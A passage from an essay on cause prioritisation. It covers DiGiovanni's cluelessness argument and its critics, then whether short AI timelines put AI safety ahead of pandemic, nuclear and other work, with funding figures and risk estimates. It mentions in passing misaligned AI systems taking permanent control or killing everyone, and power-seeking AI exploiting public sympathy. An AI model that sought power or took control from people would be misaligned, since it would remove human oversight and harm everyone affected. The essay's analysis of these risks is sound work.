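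They also see no fundamental difference between unawareness and ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases people lack information and must make trade-offs anyway. DiGiovanni replies that unaware people, unlike uncertain ones, cannot specify the outcomes they are trading off.

Another objection, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is that people making ordinary decisions also lack precise models and overlook possibilities, yet nobody thinks them clueless about which job to take or how to treat an illness. DiGiovanni accepts that the limitations are of the same kind but thinks they differ in degree. Two actions become incomparable when the limitations are severe enough that which one seems better depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks this is true of decisions about the whole future but not of many everyday decisions.

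That answer explains why the argument need not lead to general scepticism. But it makes the empirical premise a matter of degree, and DiGiovanni has no way to measure the degree. When a participant in the *AMA* asked whether people would still be clueless if they had a good theory of how movements influence transformative technologies, DiGiovanni suspected that they would, but said he could not picture what such a theory would look like.

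### Whether unknown effects cancel

MacAskill usually responds to unforeseeable effects by arguing that the chance of unexpected harm cancels out the chance of unexpected good, leaving only the effects one can estimate. This works for simple cluelessness, but DiGiovanni argues that it fails for unawareness, because when people discover a new consideration, they also learn something about those they have yet to discover.

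Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, then realises that power-seeking AI systems could exploit the sympathy this creates. This might mean that other dangers remain hidden. Or people might notice dangers more readily than benefits, and the considerations not yet found could be mostly favourable. What people find also depends on their interests and whom they talk to. DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect all these influences to balance exactly.

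One reader, Robi Rahman, thought this was good news because if new discoveries reveal which way our estimates are biased, we can correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries point in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear.

A question posted to the *AMA* on behalf of the AI model Claude tested DiGiovanni's position with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins with a black side and a grey side, and every coin biased towards grey is matched by another equally biased towards black. Someone who draws a coin at random knows nothing about its bias, but should still give it a probability of exactly one half of landing grey. DiGiovanni agreed, but he thinks there are general reasons to doubt that undiscovered considerations are symmetrical in the way the urn's contents are known to be.

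His argument is the stronger one here, because not knowing which way a set of effects leans falls short of knowing that the possibilities balance. But his argument against cancellation does not show how large any imbalance is, and a real imbalance could still be too small to matter.

### Whether best guesses beat chance

Another critic, Gregory Lewis, points to people's record on difficult forecasts. He argues that if forecasters can do better than chance on hard political questions, similar reasoning should help us guess which actions are better, at least slightly more reliably than chance. Even a slightly reliable guess would be enough to base a choice on.

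DiGiovanni points out that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences are reliable. The forecasting record is weak evidence that they are. He counters that these intuitions may reflect a bias toward noticing some considerations over others, and that explicit models give no clear answer. He thinks it is unclear how to weigh these points against the forecasting record, and that relying on intuition to weigh them would raise the same problem.

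The evidence from Tetlock's project supports part of each position. Forecasters did well at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over a 25-year period. Nobody has tested whether they can predict if such an acquisition makes the world better overall, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Lewis also thinks that people who commit to precise estimates make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni thinks this assumes what is in dispute, because judging decisions by their average results requires a precise view of which decision problems matter. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, argues that people have to choose something anyway, so they may as well act on the best number they can produce. DiGiovanni agrees that they must choose, but denies that this gives them an impartial reason to choose one option over another.

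Much of this disagreement depends on whether a rational person should have a single probability for every possibility. Someone who thinks so can reject the conceptual premise at once, and several of the argument's critics do. They still have to form a best guess about all the consequences, including the speculative and inconvenient ones. DiGiovanni says that defenders of work on existential risk have not yet spelled this out carefully enough.

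### What the 2026 competition added

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, published selected criticisms of the argument during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Aldred (2026), in *Results*, reports that the competition behind it attracted 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who has worked with DiGiovanni on cluelessness. They awarded prizes to three essays but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because none had significantly changed their minds. All three judges had worked on the problem, so their decision is better evidence of where the debate stands among specialists than of whether the argument is sound.

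One of the winners accepts the rule that A must beat B on every distribution and shows that it leads to more comparisons than DiGiovanni allows. In Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions* (2026), a person knows so little about a proposition X that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. There are three options:

- save 100 lives if X is true;
- save 100 lives if X is false;
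- save one life for certain.

Neither bet is better than saving one life for certain under every probability distribution. If X has a probability of 0.5%, betting on X saves only half a life in expectation, and betting against X likewise saves less than one life in expectation if X is almost certain. DiGiovanni's standard therefore gives no reason to prefer either bet to saving one life. Thornley thinks it would plainly be wrong to save only one.

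He then gives the person a fair coin. Heads means betting on X and tails means betting against it. If p is the probability of X, the expected number of lives saved is

½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50.

The answer is 50 whatever p is, so tossing the coin beats saving one life on every distribution. Impartial concern therefore does justify a preference, at least in this imaginary case. The example illustrates a general result that Thornley takes from Pearce (1984). Under standard assumptions, if there is no distribution in the set on which an action is the best available, some random mixture of other actions beats it on all of them.

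He concludes that people should choose an action that is uniquely best on at least one probability distribution. In practice, they could maximise expected value using the probabilities they would give if forced to name numbers. A clueless donor would then decide in almost the same way as an ordinary longtermist.

Real actions that the result rules out are harder to find. Thornley's example was a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. He argued that no amount of reflection could show $5 to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that $5 might still be exactly as good as the other two amounts, and Thornley conceded that his test did not work. He still believes that on no reasonable distribution is such a donation the best option, but showing this requires comparing it with everything else the donor could do.

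Clifton also worries that an action that is best on one distribution may be terrible on another. For someone at a relatively responsible AI company, staying could be best on some assumptions, while on others they should leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton is reluctant to let an action's being best on one distribution override other moral considerations. Thornley's rule also permits the donor to fund AI work but doesn't require it, because funding something quite different could be best on another distribution.

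Magnus Vinding, another prizewinner, objects to the rule itself. If A beats B on every distribution but one, the rule gives no preference, just as it would if the distributions were evenly split. Removing that one distribution would produce a firm preference for A. Because the boundaries of the set are vague, an arbitrary decision about which distributions to include can determine the result.

Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) proposes that preferences should come in degrees. One possible measure takes the midpoint m of each action's range of expected values and half the range's width, h:

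degree to which A is better than B = (m_A − m_B) / (h_A + h_B).

For instance, if A's value lies between −1 and 9 and B's between −6 and 4, the midpoints are 4 and −1 and both half-widths are 5. The result is 0.5 in A's favour, although the ranges overlap.

One of the judges objected that this measure can rank two actions differently once the same background consequences are added to both. Vinding gave an example with four distributions. A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1, and B has 0, 0, 0 and −2, so A has the higher midpoint. After adding −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both, A ranges from −2 to 0 and B from −1 to 1. B now has the higher midpoint, even though the difference between the actions is unchanged under every distribution. Vinding replied that this might be acceptable, and that the rule he rejects has worse implications.

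DiGiovanni doubts that grading would help with actual choices, because he sees no clear reason to think the upper end of an action's range is further from zero than the lower end. Even so, Vinding has identified a real weakness. If one extreme distribution can block a comparison, almost no actions can be compared, so the sweeping conclusion comes partly from the rule and partly from our ignorance.

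West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues instead that people who encounter a new argument often already had the relevant facts but had not yet combined them. Their estimates are like the current output of an unfinished calculation, and the new argument adds a step. On this account, when a new argument reverses an estimate, that is a reason to keep calculating, but not necessarily a reason to suspend judgement.

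### Setting aside what nobody can assess

DiGiovanni, Clifton and two colleagues have proposed bracketing as a way to act without resolving cluelessness. It means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and choosing based on the rest. A donor may have no idea whether malaria nets improve the world over the next thousand years but have good evidence that they save children now. If the donor sets aside the long-run effects, buying nets is better than doing nothing.

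Bracketing may therefore favour near-term causes. Work on AI could still be favoured if its supporters showed, without relying on the value of the distant future, that it clearly helped people already alive. A catastrophe in the next decade would be a disaster for those people whatever happened afterwards. But DiGiovanni suspects that the arrival of superintelligence will be so unfamiliar that trying to prevent a catastrophe might do more harm than good even in the near term.

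The proposal needs a principled way to decide which effects to set aside. A donor who ignores the long-run effects of malaria nets still counts the children they save. Another donor could count only one particular way in which nets might raise the risk of extinction and ignore everything else, including the children. One solution is to consider each affected person separately and ignore those for whom it is unclear which action is better.

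This solution can give strange results. Suppose that an event has an unknown probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, and that two actions give three people the following amounts of welfare.

| Action | If the event happens | If it does not | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

The first person is always better off with A. For the other two, the better action depends on the unknown probability, so the method ignores them and recommends A. Yet B produces almost twice as much total welfare whatever happens. DiGiovanni and his colleagues therefore preferred a method that uses the largest groups of people whose combined welfare can be compared. Here the largest such group is all three people, so this second method recommends B.

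The third winning essay defends the person-by-person method on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individuals, and only one individual here has a clear complaint. DiGiovanni found it well argued and moved somewhat towards its view, but he doubts that it will guide many real choices. A donation to malaria charities probably affects which people exist in the far future, and it appears good for some of them and bad for others. They therefore cannot all be set aside, and the simple case for near-term giving again faces the problem that we are clueless about the net effect.

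### Long-run causes are affected equally

If the unawareness argument is sound, people might still foresee particular lasting effects of work on AI, such as a lower chance of AI takeover, but they could not tell whether those effects would make the future better overall. The predictability claim would then fail in the sense that matters to a donor. The priority claim would fail too, because nobody could show that AI should come first by comparing total consequences.

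The argument doesn't favour other causes over work on AI, because the net effect of preventing extinction can change sign just as the net effect of preventing AI takeover can. Suppose a pandemic programme prevents extinction in one case out of a hundred, which moves 0.010 of probability out of "everything else" in DiGiovanni's table: 0.004 to the rogue AI future, 0.003 to benevolent people and 0.003 to malevolent people. These figures are invented, but with the values from version 1 they give the programme a net effect of +0.0082. If only the value of "everything else" rises, from 0 to 1.5, the top of DiGiovanni's range for it, the net effect becomes −0.0068. The value might be that high if, for example, a better civilisation would settle space in humanity's place.

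The same reasoning applies to work on nuclear war, climate change and institutional reform, and to doing nothing. A donor who accepted it would have no impartial reason to move money from AI to pandemics, or to stop giving. They would also have no impartial reason to favor malaria nets, unless they accepted some form of bracketing. DiGiovanni says only that people are probably clueless at present about how any two actions compare.

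On a milder version of the argument, unawareness makes some comparisons impossible but leaves others intact. Someone who accepts this version could judge AI work and pandemic work differently, because the two depend on different numbers of doubtful judgements. The case for preventing a pandemic depends on whether human survival is good. The case for preventing AI takeover depends on whether people would run the future better than the AI systems that replaced them, and on whether safety research speeds up the technology it is meant to restrain. By that count, moderate doubt about the direction of long-run effects would weaken the case for AI work more than the case for pandemic work.

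## The case that short timelines put AI ahead of other long-run issues

To rank work on AI against work on pandemics or nuclear war, people must be able to compare their long-run effects at least roughly. Most people who put AI first think they can. Some argue that AI work does more good, some argue that advanced AI will make much of the other work pointless, and many believe both.

### Why AI work might do more good

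80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it explains its decision to concentrate on AI. It argues that AGI could plausibly arrive within the next decade, that the risks are significant, and that fairly little work has gone into reducing them. It also argues that people can still influence AGI before laws and norms are in place. The organisation describes itself as impartial between causes and says it would back whatever did the most good over the long term.

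On this reasoning, AI outweighs other causes even if work on pandemics succeeds, and an early date strengthens the argument by leaving less time to make AI safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a rough estimate that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. It also estimates that each year of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so the risk would be 40% if superintelligence arrived in 2032 and 10% if it arrived in 2062. Both estimates are described in the paper as very uncertain. But if safety research takes time, an earlier arrival is more dangerous whatever the exact numbers.

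MacAskill gave another reason to act now in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that the next five to ten years are unusual because AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy into quite a large one. That growth can happen only once, so he expects more progress towards AGI in this period than in any other decade. If AGI has not arrived by then, he thinks the chance that it arrives in any given year will fall.

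### How large the risks are

The best-known comparison of existential risks is in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century at 1 in 10, after allowing for the serious effort he expected people to make to prevent one. The table compares this estimate with some of his others. Its last column applies the argument in the next part of this section.

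| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the century | AI risk as a multiple | Multiple if AI resets the risk after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

These are one philosopher's judgements from before the recent advances in AI, and other estimates vary. In a 2014 survey, experts gave human-level machine intelligence an average 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, well above the 5% median in the survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

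More recent evidence has not settled the dispute between specialists and superforecasters that Karger and colleagues recorded. Alexander Berger notes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that specialists have lately predicted the pace of AI progress better than superforecasters have. That is a reason to trust specialists on how fast AI will improve, but it does not show that they are right about catastrophe. Some specialists have become much more alarmed. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, said in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported.

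The good a dollar does depends on the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the dollar removes, so work on a larger risk is not automatically more valuable. By Ord's figures, a dollar spent on nuclear risk would do as much good as a dollar spent on AI risk if it removed a share 100 times as large. For engineered pandemics, a share three times as large would be enough.

### How the order of events widens the gap

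If transformative AI arrives early, AI's lead over other issues can be larger than the century-long estimates suggest. This example uses Ord's figures for AI and nuclear war, with the nuclear risk spread evenly over the century. It assumes that transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years, and that from then on nuclear risk depends on what AI does to the world and no longer on anything people did beforehand.

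Only a tenth of the nuclear risk, or 1 in 10,000, then falls before the transition, and today's work to prevent nuclear war can affect only that part. The AI risk is still 1 in 10, which is 1,000 times as large as that part and 100 times as large as the nuclear risk over the whole century.

The tenfold increase depends on the date, the even spread and the reset, not on Ord's estimates of the two risks. If Ord had thought AI was only five times as dangerous as nuclear war, the same steps would have raised the ratio to 50.

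Ord is much less sure of the date. A curve fitted to his later timelines gives an average of about 30 years of nuclear risk before the transition or the end of the century, whichever comes first. The nuclear risk over that period is about 3 in 10,000, which makes the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk about 330. The ratio more than triples even on Ord's broad timelines, but most of the extra weight on AI comes from treating a likely date as certain.

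Nuclear risk may also be spread unevenly over the century. If competition over AI raised tensions so much that half of the century's nuclear risk fell in the next ten years, the ratio would be 200.

The reset is the hardest assumption to check. It would hold if AI ended the danger of nuclear war, or if AI took over. It would fail if the arsenals and the rivalries behind them survived the transition, because a treaty signed today might still reduce the risk in 2080. If the reset has an even chance of holding, nuclear work counts in full for the first ten years and at half weight for the other ninety, which gives 5.5 in 10,000 and a ratio of about 180.

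The example simplifies by keeping the AI risk at 1 in 10, which weakens the case for putting AI first. That figure allows for the chance that AI arrives late or not at all, so anyone who knew it would arrive in ten years should probably put the risk higher.

The same deadline applies to AI work. In this example, a safety programme that needs fifteen years to produce useful results would be worth nothing, while a nuclear hotline that opened next year would still provide nearly all the value it could have before the transition. The argument therefore supports AI projects only if they finish in time.

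### How AI could make other work pointless

The reset is a mild form of undercutting. Three bolder arguments hold that AI will leave much other work with little or no value.

**Aligned AI will solve the problem.** If superintelligent AI with good aims arrives in ten years, it could develop vaccines, cheap meat substitutes and asteroid defences faster than people can. A research programme due to finish in twenty years would then add nothing. *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, a 2025 online post about effective altruism (EA), raised this idea, and a commenter replied that many people in the movement more or less agreed already. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people can leave many of the challenges of rapid technological change to aligned superintelligence, but not all of them.

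**The long-run benefits of work on other causes all depend on the transition to transformative AI going well.** If misaligned AI systems kill everyone or take permanent control, wiser parliaments and lower carbon emissions will do people no good afterwards.

Many people hold both views at once, because they expect superintelligence either to destroy humanity or to solve its problems. A simple formula shows how much this takes away from other work. Let s be the probability that aligned AI would solve a problem anyway, and m the probability that misaligned AI makes it moot. If a project's benefits are B₁ before the transition and B₂ after it, its expected value is

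V = B₁ + (1 − s − m) × B₂.

As an invented example, suppose that a tenth of a project's benefits come before the transition, s is 50%, and m is 20%. The project keeps 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37% of its original value. If it used to do twice as much good per dollar as AI work, it now does about three-quarters as much. It is still worth something, but it ranks below AI work. Its later benefits would be close to worthless only if s and m added up to nearly 100%.

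The formula leaves out any effect the project has on the transition itself, and critics of the AI-first view concentrate on such effects.

**AI will make present plans obsolete.** This argument does not depend on predicting whether AI will turn out well. MacAskill thinks AI could bring at least a century of technological progress in a decade. He imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day. A diplomat who started a ten-year plan to limit battleships in 1925 would finish it in a world with hydrogen bombs and satellites.

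Some people conclude that those working on other causes should save their resources and make new plans after the transition, although the transition could make plans for AI obsolete too. 80,000 Hours more modestly suggests that people working on any cause consider projects that produce results sooner.

### What advanced AI would do to other risks

Advanced AI could also reduce other existential risks, which makes it harder to judge whether its early arrival would be good or bad. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from going through a single dangerous transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and does not grow with time in the same way.

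An aligned superintelligence could end many state risks by inventing protective technology, or by settling space so that civilisation would survive the loss of Earth. It could also help people through other step risks. The main such risk in the paper is that synthetic biology may one day allow almost anyone to cause an existential catastrophe. People might be unable to prevent this without universal surveillance or far better international cooperation.

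Each year of delaying superintelligence gives alignment researchers more time, but it also leaves the world exposed to other dangers for another year. By the 2022 paper's estimates, a year of research cuts AI risk by about one percentage point, while a year of exposure to natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage adds about 0.003 points of risk. The reduction is roughly 300 times the increase, so delay is clearly better if these are the only other dangers.

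The comparison is closer with other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other man-made risks add up to about 8% over the century, nearly as much as his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, people would have its help with these other risks, instead of having to survive them first without its help and then face AI as well.

The paper says hurrying AI might reduce total risk if these other step risks are larger than AI risk or are growing. But the 8% risk over a century implied by Ord's estimates, spread evenly, is 0.08 percentage points a year, a twelfth of the paper's guess at how much a year of alignment research would reduce risk. On these numbers, delay would increase total risk only if the danger from other technologies fell mostly in the next few years, or if alignment research were far less productive than that. The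 paper concludes that one more year of delay might well help, but that waiting for centuries probably would not.

Delay could also raise AI risk directly. As computer chips become cheaper, more organisations can afford to build a superintelligence, including some too poor to employ a safety team. A war in the meantime could destroy the cooperation that safe development needs. The paper therefore argues for slowing dangerous technologies generally and speeding up protective ones. It also recommends work on other existential risks, partly because reducing them would make it safer to delay AI.

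Success with AI might protect people from several dangers at once, which a vaccine programme cannot do, and this is an additional reason to put AI ahead of other long-run issues. But it is a reason to prioritise only work that makes AI safer, since work that merely brings AI sooner could increase the largest risk in order to reduce smaller ones.

### Why an early date matters to people alive today

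Someone who cares only about people now living has more reason to worry about an early catastrophe than a late one, because more of those people will still be alive to be harmed. About 60 million people die each year, so more than nine in ten of those alive today will still be alive in ten years, but almost none will be in a hundred. A 10% chance of extinction ten years from now therefore means roughly 750 million expected deaths among people now living, while the same chance a century from now means almost none. A longtermist would consider the two catastrophes about equally bad.

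Anyone who gives less weight to later benefits also has more reason to put AI first if timelines are short. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life saved in ten years counts for 74% of a life saved now, and one saved in a hundred years counts for 5%.

Longtermists and people focused on the present can therefore both put AI first, but they may disagree about delay. Advanced AI might cure diseases that are killing people today, and the 2022 paper's calculation leaves out those deaths because it covers only existential risk. A year of research might reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, which by Ord's count is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives. A year's delay would mean losing at most about 60 million lives that AI could have saved, and that many only if AI could prevent every death in that year. On these figures, delay is still better for the present generation, but by a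 much smaller margin than for a longtermist.

### Who has acted on the view

80,000 Hours announced its change of strategy in April 2025. It now does little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and publishes new material on other subjects only if it meets a much higher standard. It kept its older articles online, still lists jobs outside AI, and continues to advise on biosecurity where it overlaps with AI. It called the decision a bet that might fail, and acknowledged that it would leave other causes more neglected.

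Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. The organisation then changed this to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the same strategy, which evidently did not depend on the earlier date. All twelve newsletter posts that 80,000 Hours (2026) listed between late September and the end of November were about AI, and the latest urged readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety.

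MacAskill changed his research focus after years of doubting that the present was an especially important time in history. He had reasoned that any given period is unlikely to be the crucial one, and that technological progress had been steady for a century. He told 80,000 Hours that he had since compared this reasoning with detailed forecasts by people who studied how particular technologies worked, and he thought the forecasts had done better on the coronavirus, vaccines, solar power and AI. He admitted that the comparison was informal, and it is easy to remember the forecasts that came true. He also acknowledged that superforecasters do not share many of his present views.

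In *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) proposes that effective altruists make the transition to a world with AGI a major focus while continuing to work on global health, animal welfare and pandemics. He thinks much of the most valuable work lies outside ordinary AI safety, in neglected subjects such as preventing people from using AI to seize power, the welfare of AI systems, and space governance. He describes his own focus as a plan for the next five years, after which he will reconsider. By October 2026, he was discussing in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) how donors could use their money during and after very rapid AI progress.

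Coefficient Giving made the largest change in spending. The figures below are from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training for the field | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| AI spending as a multiple of biosecurity | 5.6 | 5.4 | about 6.7 |

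In a March 2026 letter, Coefficient's chief executive, Berger, warned that its spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year, but within months it was on course to nearly triple. The head of its AI grantmaking gives short timelines as one reason for the increase, but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took longer. Another reason is that Coefficient expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them. Berger began as a sceptic, but wrote in the same letter that people with short timelines had predicted AI progress much more accurately than he had.

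Coefficient has put AI first without abandoning its other causes. It expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), so AI would receive about half. Biosecurity has grown almost as fast as AI, which is hard to explain if Coefficient believes AI will soon make pandemic work pointless. In a request for proposals reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, its biosecurity team gave rapid progress in AI and biotechnology as a reason to hurry. Coefficient has also promised some of the future returns on its AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

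Other large funders divide their money too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the billionaire Jaan Tallinn, has concentrated on AI in recent rounds, but in 2026 began trying smaller programmes on animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports. The foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024. Its two main priorities are health and "AI resilience", which includes model safety and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. Much of the health money pays for using AI against disease, so the case for that spending rests more on AI's benefits than on the AI-first view.

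These decisions show that experienced people take short timelines seriously. But they are not independent evidence, because 80,000 Hours, MacAskill and Coefficient all have roots in effective altruism and draw on much of the same research.

The new money also weakens the argument that AI is neglected. The estimates here assume that each doubling of a field's budget removes the same share of its risk, and that Coefficient's 2026 spending is each field's whole budget. On Ord's figures, AI is three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics, but it receives nearly seven times as much money, so the next dollar would do about twice as much good on pandemics as on AI. If AI arrives in ten years and resets pandemic risk, AI risk is 30 times as large as the remaining pandemic risk, and the next dollar does about 4.5 times as much good on AI. With these budgets, which of the two a donor should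 fund depends on whether the reset will happen.

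## The case for continued work on pandemics, nuclear war, climate and moral values

Some researchers who accept an early date for transformative AI doubt that it will reset other risks. In July 2025, Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good, replied to the three arguments that AI will make other work pointless. They objected to dismissing whole fields without examining particular projects, though they did not deny that AI might be the most important issue.

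### Why other work may survive the transition

They think all three arguments treat transformative AI as a single event that everything valuable in the future must pass through, when the transition could instead be a long series of changes that reach some places and industries well before others. A study of how to build up healthcare in a poor country would be wasted if AI changed everything there next year, but could be very useful if the change took twenty years.

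In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under one government that held all the major weapons. None of these happened, and conventional armies and diplomacy continued to matter. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, though. Nuclear weapons could not do research or replace workers, so there was no reason to expect them to change most of the economy.

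One argument for continuing this work is that aligned AI may not solve everything, because an invention is only one step. Someone must also make it practical, pay for it and persuade people to use it. Good treatments for HIV exist, for example, but political changes in the United States have taken away much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them. One estimate is that political failure of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Aligned AI might also make some problems worse. If it followed the preferences that most people show in what they buy, it could make factory farming cheaper and larger.

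Readers challenged their claim that lab-grown meat would need years of construction even after AI had found a cheap way to make it. One reader argued that investors much richer than today's could build many factories at once, perhaps within a couple of years. They conceded in reply that construction was a weak part of their argument, and relied instead on social and legal barriers. In a separate discussion among animal advocates, another critic finds it odd to expect AI to transform technology while everything else about society stays the same. That objection counts against any plan that assumes today's politics will outlast the transition, but it gives no reason to think the new politics would be kinder to animals.

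Supporters of continued work point out that a worldwide nuclear war, like misaligned AI, would make most projects pointless, yet hardly anyone wants to stop all other work until the danger of nuclear war is gone. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, other projects keep their value in the remaining 90% of cases.

They also doubt that people should postpone this work until AI's effects are clearer. A field that pauses loses its experts and funding, and may have neither when it needs them. Some knowledge will also remain valid. For example, the arrival of AI probably won't change whether chickens suffer, or from what. They add that if nobody can tell whether AI will help or hinder a plan, the possibilities may cancel out and leave the plan as good as it was. DiGiovanni's objection to cancelling unknown effects also applies here.

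The most general argument for continuing this work is that the uncertainty that undermines it undermines AI work too. Future AI systems and the laws around them may differ so much from today's that current safety research and policy proposals are useless. Some safety work may even bring dangerous systems sooner. This seems right, but an AI project has to stay relevant until the transition and improve it, while a project meant to help animals in 2060 has to stay relevant until the transition and then survive it.

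### A test for whether AI will solve a problem

Clatterbuck and the co-author propose four questions for judging whether a project can safely be left to AI:

- How many separate things must go right? A project may need an invention, money, a change in the law and a change in people's attitudes. The more of these it needs, and the more independent they are, the less likely AI is to solve the problem alone.
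- Is AI good at those things? They are most confident about invention, fairly confident about cutting costs, and much less confident about political and cultural change.
- Will AI also help the other side?
- When does the project pay off? Work that does real good within a year or two has less to fear from AI than work that needs fifty.

The table applies the first three questions to four projects. The malaria and meat examples are theirs.

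| Project | What it needs besides an invention | Who could use AI against it |
|---|---|---|
| New malaria drugs | Clinics and money for distribution | Almost nobody, unless someone designs a weapon |
| Cheap substitutes for meat | Willing buyers and approval from regulators | Meat companies |
| A nuclear arms treaty | Agreement between rival governments | Each government's own military planners |
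| Checks on orders of synthetic DNA | Laws, and suppliers who obey them | People trying to get round the checks |

By this test, malaria drugs are the project a donor could most reasonably leave to AI. But people are dying of malaria now, and an insecticide-treated net lasts only about three years. So, as one reader noted, donors would have little reason to stop buying nets even if AGI arrived very soon.

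The test's results depend on what AI will be good at, which people have a poor record of predicting. Its designers admit this weakness and describe their own ratings of different causes as illustrations only.

### Whether AI work still does more good

The most persistent critic of the reply thought it addressed the wrong argument. In the critic's view, the main reason to put AI first is that work on AI outweighs other work. The critic found this very plausible in nearly every case and saw nothing in the reply that counted against it.

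The response was that comparing whole fields was too large a task for one article. It did give two reasons to doubt that AI always outweighs other work. Some large projects on factory farming or climate change might do enormous good in areas where AI makes little difference. AI can also make a project more valuable. For example, restricting the ingredients for biological weapons achieves little if lack of knowledge is the main thing stopping people from building them, but it matters a great deal if AI supplies that knowledge. The critic expected such cases to be rare, because taking AI into account will not usually make an already excellent project look much better.

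Another reader suggested, as a compromise, that AI reduces the value of other work by perhaps 50% to 90%. Clatterbuck's side agreed that AI lowers the expected value of many projects, but rejected applying the same discount to all of them, because AI makes some problems worse and raises the stakes of some decisions.

The formula for a project's value under undercutting can include this effect. Let k be the factor by which AI increases the good a project does before the transition. Then

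V = k × B₁ + (1 − s − m) × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are again the benefits before and after the transition, and s and m the chances that AI solves the problem or makes it moot. The project in the earlier example, with a tenth of its benefits coming early, kept 37% of its value. If AI makes the problem five times as bad before the transition, so that k is 5, it keeps 77%. A project with half its benefits coming early would keep 65% when k is 1, but would be worth 2.65 times as much as before when k is 5. AI therefore does most for projects that pay off quickly against a danger it is making worse.

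A project that gains value may still do less good than the best AI work. One reader worried that people would take the reply as permission to adapt their current work without asking whether they could do much more good elsewhere. Clatterbuck and the co-author accepted that risk.

### Pandemics

Engineered pandemics are the clearest candidate for a danger that AI increases. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had gained certain abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The researchers then ran that test and found that models already matched the team, which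 the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.

Answering questions about virology is easier than growing a virus. In 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus in a real laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of those with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it.

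After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

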